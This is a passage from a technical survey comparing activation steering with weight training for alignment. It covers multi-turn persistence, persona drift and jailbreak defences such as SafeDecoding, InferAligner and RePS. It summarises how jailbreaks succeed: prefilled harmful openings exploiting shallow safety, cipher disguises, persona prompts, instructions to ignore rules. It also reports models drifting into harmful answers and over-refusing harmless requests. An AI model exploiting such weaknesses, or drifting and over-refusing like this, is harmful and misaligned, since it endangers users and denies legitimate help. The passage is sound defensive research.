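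Two further results make it doubtful that these vectors recreate what the model does naturally. In the settings Shih and colleagues examined, the vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as large as the typical difference between the model's activations with scrambled and with correct examples. Scaled down to that typical size, the vectors had almost no effect. When Shih and colleagues swapped which of two labels stood for the correct answer, the unsteered models usually followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse. Such vectors are therefore likely to fail when the format of a task changes.

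These experiments used word tasks, and the test of size used one selected task per model. Alignment vectors may act differently. Wang and colleagues scaled their extracted vectors to match the size of what LoRA added, and the vectors still had an effect, so steering does not always require oversized vectors.

### Images and video

The closest match between vectors and weight changes comes from image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took eight public diffusion models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning. Meral and colleagues froze each original model and fitted a set of vectors so that its predictions matched those of the improved one. The vectors were the same for every prompt but could differ between layers, between text and image tokens, and between early and late steps of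 the process that turns noise into an image or video.

The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. One of the rewards was for writing requested words legibly in the picture, a skill that seems like it must depend on the prompt. Vectors trained directly with reinforcement learning, starting from zero, gained slightly more than the models with changed weights on both rewards tested.

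Averaging the activation changes worked much less well than fitting the vectors. It recovered 12% to 79% of the gain on the image models, and 21.5% for legible text, where fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. As on AxBench, a poor result for an averaged vector is therefore weak evidence against fixed vectors in general.

Fixed vectors fell short when supervised training had taught the model something new. For small updates that taught an image model to draw six fictional people, vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and for four other new subjects they recovered 73% to 95%. A LoRA update with the same number of parameters as the vectors recovered more, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the gap. On the models improved by reinforcement learning, the same-size LoRA had no detectable advantage. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards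 what it can already do. A vector can do that too, but it can't store the details of an unfamiliar face.

They also explain how a constant shift can have a different effect on each prompt. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text and the rest to the image. If every text key, the vector that attention compares with the token's query q, moves by the same amount δ, the odds change by a factor that depends on the query:

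m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ/√d)

where d is the dimension of the keys. A token with m = 20% and an exponent of 1 now gives the text 40% of its attention, while one whose query is perpendicular to δ still gives it 20%. Experiments on one image model support this route. When image tokens read the text as the unsteered model represented it, the vectors kept only 10% to 21% of their gains, and the models trained by reinforcement learning kept about a quarter of theirs.

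The result may not carry over to language. The formula relies on separate vectors for text and image tokens, which move the text keys relative to the image keys. In a language model that receives one vector at every position, all the keys shift together, and to a first approximation a common shift cancels out of the attention weights. This effect therefore mostly disappears, though a vector can still act in other ways, such as through the change in queries that Wang and colleagues found. Small deviations can also build up over a language model's response, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Finally, the rewards were for better pictures on prompts similar to those used for fitting. The experiments didn't require the model to refuse some requests and grant others, or test it on a deliberate change of topic.

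### The same test in language

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, although it concerned mathematics instead of alignment. They used reinforcement learning to train either one vector per layer, a LoRA update or all the weights. They trained on either GSM8K's school problems or the harder MATH problems, and tested each model on both. The table gives average accuracy over four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

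| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 24.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| GSM8K | MATH | 15.9% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| MATH | MATH | 15.9% | 47.4% | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| MATH | GSM8K | 24.3% | 68.8% | 73.0% | 72.1% |

After training on GSM8K, the vectors scored 4.5 points below full training on familiar problems but 2.9 points above it on MATH. After training on MATH, they scored 1.3 points below full training on familiar problems and 3.3 points below it on GSM8K. Neither approach transferred better in both directions.

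Some of the gain probably comes from format. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, and two of the untrained models scored about 1% on school arithmetic, which is too low to reflect their ability. A vector is well suited to teaching this kind of habit. A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the last layer's vector acted mainly on the first word of the response, favouring openings such as "To" and "Step".

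LoRA did better than the vectors in three of the four rows, and Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the activations. Adila and colleagues edit activations in a way that depends on the input, which allows similar control. Their edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. But they did not test the edits under distribution shift, where a rule fitted to familiar activations could fail in ways that a constant vector cannot.

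## Simulated conversations and long contexts

In a long conversation, steering has an advantage over an instruction. An instruction appears once, and the model tends to attend to it less as the conversation grows. A steering vector acts on every new token, so it acts as strongly in turn 20 as in turn 1. But if steering makes one reply slightly repetitive, that reply becomes part of the context for the next one, which is also steered, so the repetition can build up.

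The model's cache can add to the problem. To avoid repeating work for each new token, a transformer stores the attention keys and values from every earlier position. Steering changes the activations from which later layers compute those keys and values, so the cache carries traces of earlier steering even where the text looks normal.

A fine-tuned model's changed weights also act on every token, and theory alone isn't enough to tell which approach lasts longer. Most available experiments compare steering with prompting or other kinds of steering.

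### A fixed push against growing evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a simple model of how steering and context combine. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and measured how often it answered as someone with a given trait would. The traits included psychopathy and moral nihilism. Before each question they placed up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character, and they steered the model at various strengths. If p is the probability of an in-character answer, their model is

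log [p / (1 − p)] = b + a·m + γ·N^q

where b is the model's leaning with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ measure how much steering and examples count. The exponent q is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and q = 0.5, and suppose a developer steers against the trait.

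| Examples in context | No steering | m = −2 | m = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Steering subtracts the same amount from the trait's log-odds at every context length, but the evidence from the examples keeps growing and eventually outweighs it. Stronger steering only delays the point at which the trait takes over, from 36 examples to 64 or 100.

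The formula fits the data well. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples at which the trait took over, with a correlation of 0.97. Some of this success comes from the choice of task, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, and a yes-or-no answer can't become repetitive or incoherent. The effect of steering was linear only within a limited range of strengths. In some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

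The same reasoning may apply to trained-in alignment. If safety training mainly lowers b, enough bad examples will overcome it too. Training would be more durable if it also lowered γ, the weight the model gives to each example, but the experiment did not compare models before and after safety training.

In an ordinary conversation, the examples are the model's own earlier replies. Whether good or bad, these should make similar replies more likely later. If steering makes the early replies good, its effect could therefore last longer than the table suggests.

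### Ten turns with an adapter and a LoRA update

*DIAL* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing steering with changed weights. It trains a small adapter that takes an instruction, such as to bring a given concept into every answer, and edits a frozen model's activations at one layer. At each token, the adapter computes a direction and a threshold from the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations. If the current activation falls below the threshold along that direction, the adapter raises it to the threshold and may also rescale it. Otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged.

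The adapter learns to imitate a more expensive decoding method, classifier-free guidance, which runs the model both with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

p(v) ∝ π_with(v)^α · π_without(v)^(1−α)

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting. At α = 2, if the instruction doubles a token's probability from 10% to 20%, the formula doubles it again, giving the token a weight of 0.2² / 0.1 = 0.4 before rescaling. The study also used the same signal to train a LoRA update instead of an adapter. The LoRA model reads the concept and the desired strength from a short line at the start of its response.

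For the conversation test, the researchers joined ten AxBench requests for each concept into a ten-turn conversation and kept every reply in the context. They gave the prompted model its instruction in the first user message and the LoRA model its line in the first response. The adapter acted on every token at α = 2. Judges gave concept and overall scores on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
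|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Prompting | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The adapter's effect clearly lasted longest, though it also weakened. Over turns 2 to 10, the adapter scored 0.65 points lower than when the model received the same requests separately.

The LoRA update trained the model to respond to a line of text, and from the second turn on there was no such line before its response. The adapter had access to the instruction at every token. The LoRA model's response to a cue faded, which is closer to forgetting an instruction than to losing a trained disposition. Safety training normally aims at behaviour that needs no cue, so this result does not show that trained-in alignment fades faster than steering.

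When the researchers restated the condition in every turn, the LoRA model's overall score at turn 10 was 1.36, compared with 1.34 for prompting and 1.47 for prompting combined with the adapter. The LoRA model with a repeated cue thus scored much higher than the adapter by itself (0.75), which reverses the apparent ranking of the two methods. This comparison isn't quite fair to the adapter, because the repeated lines also put the concept's name into the context.

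The LoRA model's first reply was full of the concept and remained in the context, yet the model's score fell from 1.62 to 0.46 at turn 2. In terms of the log-odds model, one good reply was evidently too little evidence to keep the behaviour going. Part of the drop could be reasonable, since the requests were separate tasks and a model may apply an instruction only to the task it came with. Prompting's score fell from 1.44 to 0.64 in the same step, which seems too sudden to be explained by attention decaying gradually over a long exchange.

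The adapter had learned only from single-turn responses, so a tenth turn was a distribution shift. To train a second version, the researchers placed one to four earlier, unrelated turns of 200 to 700 tokens before half of the training requests. They changed nothing else about the data, the objective or the adapter's design. The new version's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns, while the original's was 0.75 at turn 10. Training took 12.0 GPU-hours instead of 4.06.

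This is the most encouraging result for steering in long conversations, especially since the added turns were unrelated to the concept. It suggests that most of the adapter's decline came from the data used to fit it, and that steering need not wear off within ten turns. The LoRA model with the same extra training still lost the concept from turn 2 when it got its cue line only once, and scored 0.12 at turn 10, as expected if the missing cue was the problem.

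More context doesn't always produce better steering. Bigelow and colleagues found that averaged vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors from a single question, even when the prompts were the same length. They have no explanation for this. Their result may not conflict with the adapter result, because an adapter can learn to adjust its edits to a longer context, whereas an averaged vector is only a difference in activations.

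### Twenty turns of text

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, used fixed vectors to steer Qwen3-8B in conversations twice as long. They tested five AxBench concepts, including islands and pharmaceutical regulation, with six conversations per concept for each method. After the opening request, the user's follow-ups made sense only given the earlier replies. A language model judged whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was fluent. The table gives the average share of acceptable replies in the first three turns and in the last three.

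| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference of averages | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Replies generated with a system prompt stayed perfectly fluent but gradually lost the concept. When the model was steered with the standard difference of averages, it mentioned the concept as often at the end as at the beginning, but the text fell into repetition loops. An evaluation that counted only mentions of the concept would have found no decline in standard steering.

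The new method, contrastive covariance steering, tries to remove whatever a vector picks up by accident. It subtracts the average activation over all concepts from the target concept's average, then keeps only the part of the difference that lies along directions where activations are large for the target and small for other concepts. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. This lowered the unfiltered vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector kept 88% of its score.

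A cleaner vector may well last longer because it does less damage to each reply. In the first three turns, only 65% of replies were fluent with the difference of averages and 39% with RepE, a related method, and these were the methods whose fluency later collapsed. This fits the idea that small errors compound through the context. But Xenos and colleagues chose each method's strength for its performance on the first turn, and a weaker setting might have kept replies fluent for longer while expressing the concept less strongly. They also kept the steered cache throughout, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the cache and how much from the text.

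The new method's final lead over the system prompt is less secure than its lead over the other vectors. Each percentage covers 90 replies from 30 conversations, so the difference between 80% and 71% is about eight replies, and one of the five concepts could account for all of it. The system prompt also appeared only once. In the ten-turn test above, repeating the instruction raised prompting's overall score at turn 10 from 0.25 to 1.34, so simply repeating the system prompt might have closed this gap too.

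The judge may also be unreliable. On 296 single replies, its fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human raters. But they disagreed mostly over whether text was good or almost perfect. In the twenty-turn test, the judge only had to decide whether text was at least somewhat fluent, and a reply stuck in a loop is easy to recognize.

The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on the same concepts. Such a model would not rely on a prompt whose effect fades or an added vector that disrupts its text. It might have beaten every method in the table or also fallen into loops.

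### Honesty and compassion under a hostile prompt

Concepts such as islands are easy to measure but have little to do with alignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests steering on more relevant behaviour, again over several turns. The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in its system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A second, unsteered copy of the model played the user.

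The honesty test had 20 scenarios. In each, the assistant had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and was hiding several facts about it. The user asked about one of these facts in each of five turns. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations in which a distressed user looked for support.

The study compared steering with a constant vector to two methods that change a token's activation only if it falls on the bad side of a boundary. A simple classifier sets this boundary along the steering direction, between good and bad activations. One method moves the activation to a fixed target on the good side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so at full strength an activation one unit short of the boundary ends up one unit past it.

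All three methods restored honesty and compassion and maintained them throughout the conversations. In the honesty test, coherence stayed close to that of the same model with an honest system prompt. Over the ten turns of the compassion test, coherence declined with the constant vector but not with the selective methods.

The methods differed more clearly in how much repetition they produced. The researchers counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts rise in any conversation as earlier text accumulates, so they must be compared with counts from unsteered conversations. The constant vector produced the most repetition and the reflection method the least. In the honesty test, the reflection method produced about as much repetition as the honest model did without steering.

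Selective steering therefore seems to avoid much of the compounding damage. A plausible reason is that once the model is writing honestly, most of its activations should lie on the good side of the boundary, so the method mostly stops intervening. A constant vector continues to change the activations however honest the text already is.

Steering that stays on for a whole conversation also affects answers to ordinary questions. At the strengths chosen for these tests, the constant vector lowered the model's scores on all three general benchmarks tested, including MMLU. The reflection method preserved scores best. The fixed-target method preserved them well when steering for compassion, but lowered them somewhat when steering Llama for honesty. Activations from neutral text lay close to the honesty boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method also corrected text that had nothing to do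 with honesty.

The hostile system prompt stayed the same throughout these conversations, while the assistant's honest replies accumulated. If the log-odds model is right, the context should have become more favourable to steering as the conversation went on, which makes this an easier test than one in which a user keeps adding examples of dishonesty. The conversations were also short, at five and ten turns. The result shows that the effect of steering can last, but not whether the effect of training would last longer, because the researchers didn't fine-tune a model to stay honest under the same prompts.

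### Drift in the trained assistant

Trained-in alignment can weaken during a conversation even when nobody is steering the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer a set of questions as itself and again in up to 275 roles, such as a ghost, a pirate or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's usual assistant character. The result is a direction called the assistant axis, and activations further along it are more typical of the trained assistant.

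Other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed in their usual range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with three simulated users, none of which attempted a jailbreak.

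Models further from the assistant tend to behave more harmfully. In another test, Lu and colleagues put the model into one of the 275 roles in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. Models still close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But distance isn't harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

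The model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, so the data only partly support the idea of a gradual "drift". The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A therapy conversation moves further from the assistant largely because its messages become more emotional. The change is also reversible. In one example, Qwen played a dealer in inside information, and a series of practical questions brought it back towards the assistant. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, having consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

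Lu and colleagues use activation capping to hold a model in place. This form of projection-based steering sets an activation's component along the assistant axis to a target τ only if the component is below τ. Despite the name, this version sets a floor. If τ is 10, an activation with a component of 4 gets a push of 6, and one with a component of 12 gets none. At least along this axis, the push grows as the context pulls the model further away. A constant vector's push stays the same, so in the log-odds illustration, a sufficiently long context outweighs it by continuing to add evidence.

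Lu and colleagues capped eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama, with τ at the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona as a jailbreak, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The researchers picked the best setting from a sweep over these same tests, so new tests would probably show a somewhat worse trade-off. Unsteered models had given harmful responses to 65% to 89% of such prompts, so after a 60% cut, at least a quarter of the prompts would still draw harmful responses.

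Those were single prompts. For long conversations, the evidence for capping is a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed a user's messages to a capped model. Without capping, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that it was becoming conscious, and Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously, and Llama identified signs of serious distress. The user's messages had all been written in response to the uncapped model, so they couldn't reflect these better replies. Lu and colleagues found that this mismatch didn't greatly disrupt the conversations, but the replays don't show how a real user would have responded. Measuring the rate of harmful replies over many complete conversations would provide much stronger evidence.

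The trained assistant character drifted in some conversations, and capping, a decoding-time method, helped to stabilize it. But capping depended on the training, because the axis points towards a character that training had produced. Capping an untrained model along the same axis would not turn it into a safe assistant. Lu and colleagues also suggest training models to hold their character more firmly, but they did not test whether that would work better than capping. They studied open models without reasoning, well behind the frontier of 2026.

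### Long documents and real use

Even the longest of these conversations is short for a long context. Twenty replies of at most 300 tokens total at most 6,000 tokens, plus the user's messages. A hundred pages of pasted text would be about ten times as long. *DIAL* added at most 2,800 tokens to a request in its long-context training, and notes that its benchmarks don't cover long documents.

Tests on long conversations are also a poor substitute for tests on long documents. A document that someone else wrote contains no steered replies for the model to copy, but steering at every position changes how the model represents the whole document before it answers. If a vector slightly distorts the representation of each sentence, a particular fact could become hard to find. A useful test would hide a fact at different depths in texts of, say, 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, and record whether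 the model finds it and whether the steered behaviour persists. The selective methods should do better if they leave most neutral text alone, but the trouble with the honesty boundary on Llama shows that they don't always do so.

None of these studies ran the same conversations with both a steered model and a model fine-tuned to show the same behaviour without a cue. A small change to the ten-turn test would allow this comparison. For each concept, researchers could train a LoRA update that always expresses it, adjust its strength until it matches the adapter's score of 1.55 on the first turn, and then run all ten turns. They should do this once with both the LoRA update and the adapter trained on single turns, and once with both trained on longer contexts, because the length of the training context made a large difference to the adapter. The studies also compared only activation steering,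 prompting and LoRA, so they don't show whether best-of-N or proxy tuning holds up over many turns.

Every user in these conversations was a script or another language model, so the results may not carry over to real use. Adversarial users, who adapt their messages until one works, are a harder case. The added computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to real use. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter in *DIAL* kept 96% to 99% of normal throughput in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, although the first token arrived up to 45% later with large batches. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, still describe using activation capping in production as an open challenge.

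## Jailbreak tests

Jailbreak tests are either fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, researchers collect the attack prompts in advance and use the same ones against every defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the prompt after seeing how the defended model responds. A defence can do well on a fixed test merely because the prompts were designed for a different model, so adaptive tests are better evidence of how well a defence will resist attacks.

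Adaptive attackers also get several tries. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of a single try from 70% to 30%. With ten independent tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once only falls from almost 100% to 97%.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training mostly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a response and leaves later ones much as they were. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls this weakness "shallow safety alignment".

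They first showed that starting a response with a refusal prevents most harmful answers, even from an untuned model. The untuned Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When they started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the untuned Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by teaching only the opening. The chat versions of these models opened about 96% of their responses with a stock refusal phrase.

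Qi and colleagues then compared each chat model with its untuned version, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions' next-token probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than later on, so the training offers little protection once a response has begun harmfully. As the harmful opening grew longer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

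The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has started answering a harmful request. In SFT, people rarely write examples of this. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own responses, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalize.

Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Training on these examples moved the chat model's probabilities further from the untuned model's at later tokens and made the model more robust to several common types of attack. Shallow safety is therefore at least partly a result of the training data, and changing the weights can make safety deeper.

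### Training and unseen attack styles

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested how far DPO safety training generalizes to new attacks. They took four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each on examples that paired a safe response with an unsafe one the model itself had written. They then tested the models on topics and attack styles absent from the training data.

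The training cut attack success rates by 10% to 30%, and most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples. The improvement was fairly even across topics but varied a lot between attack styles. Adding more attack styles to the training data made no significant difference, while adding more examples did. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

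The unseen styles were less varied than you might expect from their number. Seven of the nine were variants from a single source, and another came from a source that also supplied two of the training styles. The attacks were also fixed, so the result doesn't show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. With close to 4,000 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model became the safest of the four, but it refused over 20% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable at this scale.

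Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies a version in which a stronger reasoning model reads a safety policy and writes out its reasoning and a response. A smaller model then learns to imitate both without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang tested two models trained this way with an adaptive attack, in which another language model revises each prompt over up to eight rounds.

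| Model | Ordinary instruction tuning | Deliberative alignment | Deliberative alignment with best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 18% | 18% |

Training changed attack success a lot on the Qwen model and moderately on the Llama model, but adding best-of-N selection barely changed it. This selection method doesn't use a reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang had noticed that unsafe responses leave the trained model's internal activations closer to those of the model it started from, so their method returns the response for which the two sets of activations differ most.

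On three fixed sets of harmful prompts, the same selection method had reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35%. Repeated tries explain some of the difference. If the eight rounds were independent tries, cutting each try's chance of success by a third would lower 68% to about 52% and 18% to about 12%, but the actual benefit was smaller. The attacker may have found prompts for which nearly all the samples were unsafe. These two models may also have benefited less than average, since the fixed-set figures cover 42 combinations of models.

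The experiment added selection to a model that training had already made safer, so it was not a fair comparison between best-of-N and training. A selector with an accurate reward model could do better than this one, which relies on similarity to the starting model. The similarity-based selector hardly helped ordinary instruction-tuned models, even with fixed prompts.

### InferAligner against safety fine-tuning

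A few studies have compared steering and safety training on the same jailbreak test. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B for finance, medicine or mathematics. The resulting models had little resistance to harmful requests. Their method is a form of conditional steering. A gate checks whether the activations at the end of the prompt look more like those for harmful or harmless requests. If the match is to harmful requests, the system adds a safety vector at every token position. The vector comes from Llama 2 chat, which Meta had trained for safety.

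They compared this with two trained alternatives. One added 100 harmful requests, paired with safe responses, to the fine-tuning data. The other fine-tuned Llama 2 chat instead of the base model on the same specialist data. The test combined 50 harmful requests with ten jailbreak templates. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on the specialist task.

| Model | Finance | Medicine | Mathematics |
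|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 48.2%, 92.9% | 21.4%, 42.7% | 42.2%, 39.0% |
| Safety SFT | 13.4%, 92.9% | 0.6%, 40.1% | 14.0%, 36.7% |
| Tuned from Llama 2 chat | 1.0%, 93.7% | 1.4%, 40.6% | 2.6%, 36.8% |
| InferAligner | 0.2%, 92.9% | 0.0%, 42.7% | 0.0%, 39.0% |

InferAligner had the lowest attack success rate in every field and left accuracy unchanged. But safety SFT is a weak baseline because it used 100 safety examples, whereas InferAligner's vector draws on all the safety training behind Llama 2 chat. The models tuned from Llama 2 chat also benefit from that training, and InferAligner's attack success rate is only 0.8 to 2.6 points lower than theirs.

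The test also favoured InferAligner's gate. Wang and colleagues fitted the gate on 64 harmful requests from AdvBench and took the test requests from the rest of that collection. They chose the steering strength using 40 of the remaining requests. The safety SFT examples came from a different collection, so only the SFT model had to generalize to a new source of harmful requests.

Much of InferAligner's protection seems to come from the gate that detects harmful requests. Wang and colleagues report a similar effect from a simpler version that returns a fixed refusal whenever the gate detects such a request. InferAligner should therefore fail on attacks that the gate doesn't recognize.

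Later results on newer models are consistent with this. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, tested InferAligner on three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) against seven types of attack. InferAligner blocked 66% to 72% of attacks on average, compared with 30% to 45% for the models alone. On Llama and Qwen, it blocked none of the attacks that disguise a request with a cipher, and on Gemma it blocked only 24% of them. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On Llama, the model answered 80% of harmless requests that look suspicious, down from 94% without InferAligner.

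Zhao and colleagues' own method, AdaSteer, changes the steering strength from prompt to prompt. It steers harder towards refusal when a prompt's activations lie further from those of requests the model already refuses, and it steers towards compliance when the prompt looks harmless. AdaSteer blocked 86% to 92% of the attacks, including 75% to 88% of the cipher attacks. A fixed strength was evidently one of the problems with earlier steering. However, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the method on a small set of jailbreak prompts. They tested it on different prompts but, unlike Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, do not describe holding back whole attack styles.

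### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, change only the first two tokens of a response. They begin by making an expert, a copy of the model with a LoRA update trained on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. During generation, the system considers only tokens that both models rank highly, and gives each a probability proportional to

p(v) + α · (p₊(v) − p(v))

where p is the original model's probability, p₊ is the expert's, and α is 3. This resembles proxy tuning, but it works with probabilities instead of logits and the expert is as large as the model it guides. Suppose the original model gives an agreeable first word 60% and a refusing one 20%, while the expert gives them 45% and 35%. The formula turns these into 15% and 65%, so the system refuses much more readily than the expert alone.

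The tests of the method used fixed prompts from six types of attack. On Vicuna 7B, a weakly aligned model from 2023, the average attack success rate fell from 83% to 4%. On Llama 2 7B chat, which is better aligned, it fell from 10% to 1%. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, Vicuna's score dropped from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took only 3% to 7% longer, because the method uses the expert model only for the first two tokens.

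These attack success rates depend on a search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a response that apologizes and then complies would count as safe. Xu and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 responses, the model refused a harmful request and then agreed to it. GPT-4 also rated how harmful the responses were, and its ratings suggest that this didn't happen often in the main tests. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's responses to the attacks averaged between 1.08 and 1.44 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5.

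SafeDecoding deliberately changes only the first few tokens of a response. It works because Vicuna and Llama tend to stay consistent with their opening words, the same tendency that makes trained-in safety easy to bypass. ALIGNBEAM also blends only the first few tokens, so it depends on this tendency too. An attack would defeat these methods if it let the model start with a refusal and then got it to comply, or if the expert didn't recognize the request as harmful.

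The main comparison covers six other run-time defences but not the expert answering on its own, which is the most relevant trained-in alternative because it uses the same 36 requests. The comparison therefore does not show whether the formula's extra push makes SafeDecoding safer than the expert or whether the two perform about equally.

### RePS: vectors and prompts under the same attacks

RePS, the training objective for steering that Wu and colleagues introduced in their work on improved representation steering, learns from pairs of responses to the same instruction. One response, y_c, contains a given concept, and the other, y, does not. Training uses two differences:

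Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y_c|) · log p(y_c | x, vector added) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x, vector added)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) · log p(y | x, direction removed) − (1/|y_c|) · log p(y_c | x, direction removed)

The method minimizes −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). The bars denote length in tokens. The first term trains the vector to make the concept more likely when the system adds it. The second trains it to make the concept less likely when the system removes any positive component of the activations along the vector. Like DPO, the method learns from preferences, but it doesn't keep the steered model close to the original one. The weights β⁺ and β⁻ are at least 1, and β⁺ grows when the original model assigns a low probability to the response with the concept.

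The same vector can therefore suppress a concept, and Wu and colleagues tested how well the suppression withstands a user's attempts to override it. They used 20 simple rules that a developer might put in a system prompt. For comparison, they stated the rule in text, either before or after the user's request. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the model suppresses the concept, writes fluently and follows the rest of the request.

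| Method, under attack | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated before the request | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Rule stated after the request | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The vector did much better than either prompt. Prompts did worse on larger models, probably because models that follow instructions well also follow an instruction to ignore the rule. A user can't cancel a vector by telling the model to ignore it, though the user's text can still affect how the model responds to the vector. A second attack used a long prompt with many examples of broken rules. Against this attack, the vector did much better than a rule stated before the request and about as well as a rule stated after it.

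In a separate test on AxBench concepts, with no attack, prompting suppressed the concepts better than the vector did. The vector is therefore better only under attacks on the prompt.

Wu and colleagues also trained LoRA updates with RePS, but used only vectors in the suppression tests. Users can't alter a LoRA update either, so it might resist these attacks equally well. The rules had nothing to do with harm. Suppressing a rule-based feature of the text is easier to specify than refusing dangerous requests while answering similar harmless ones.

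### The safety cost of benign steering

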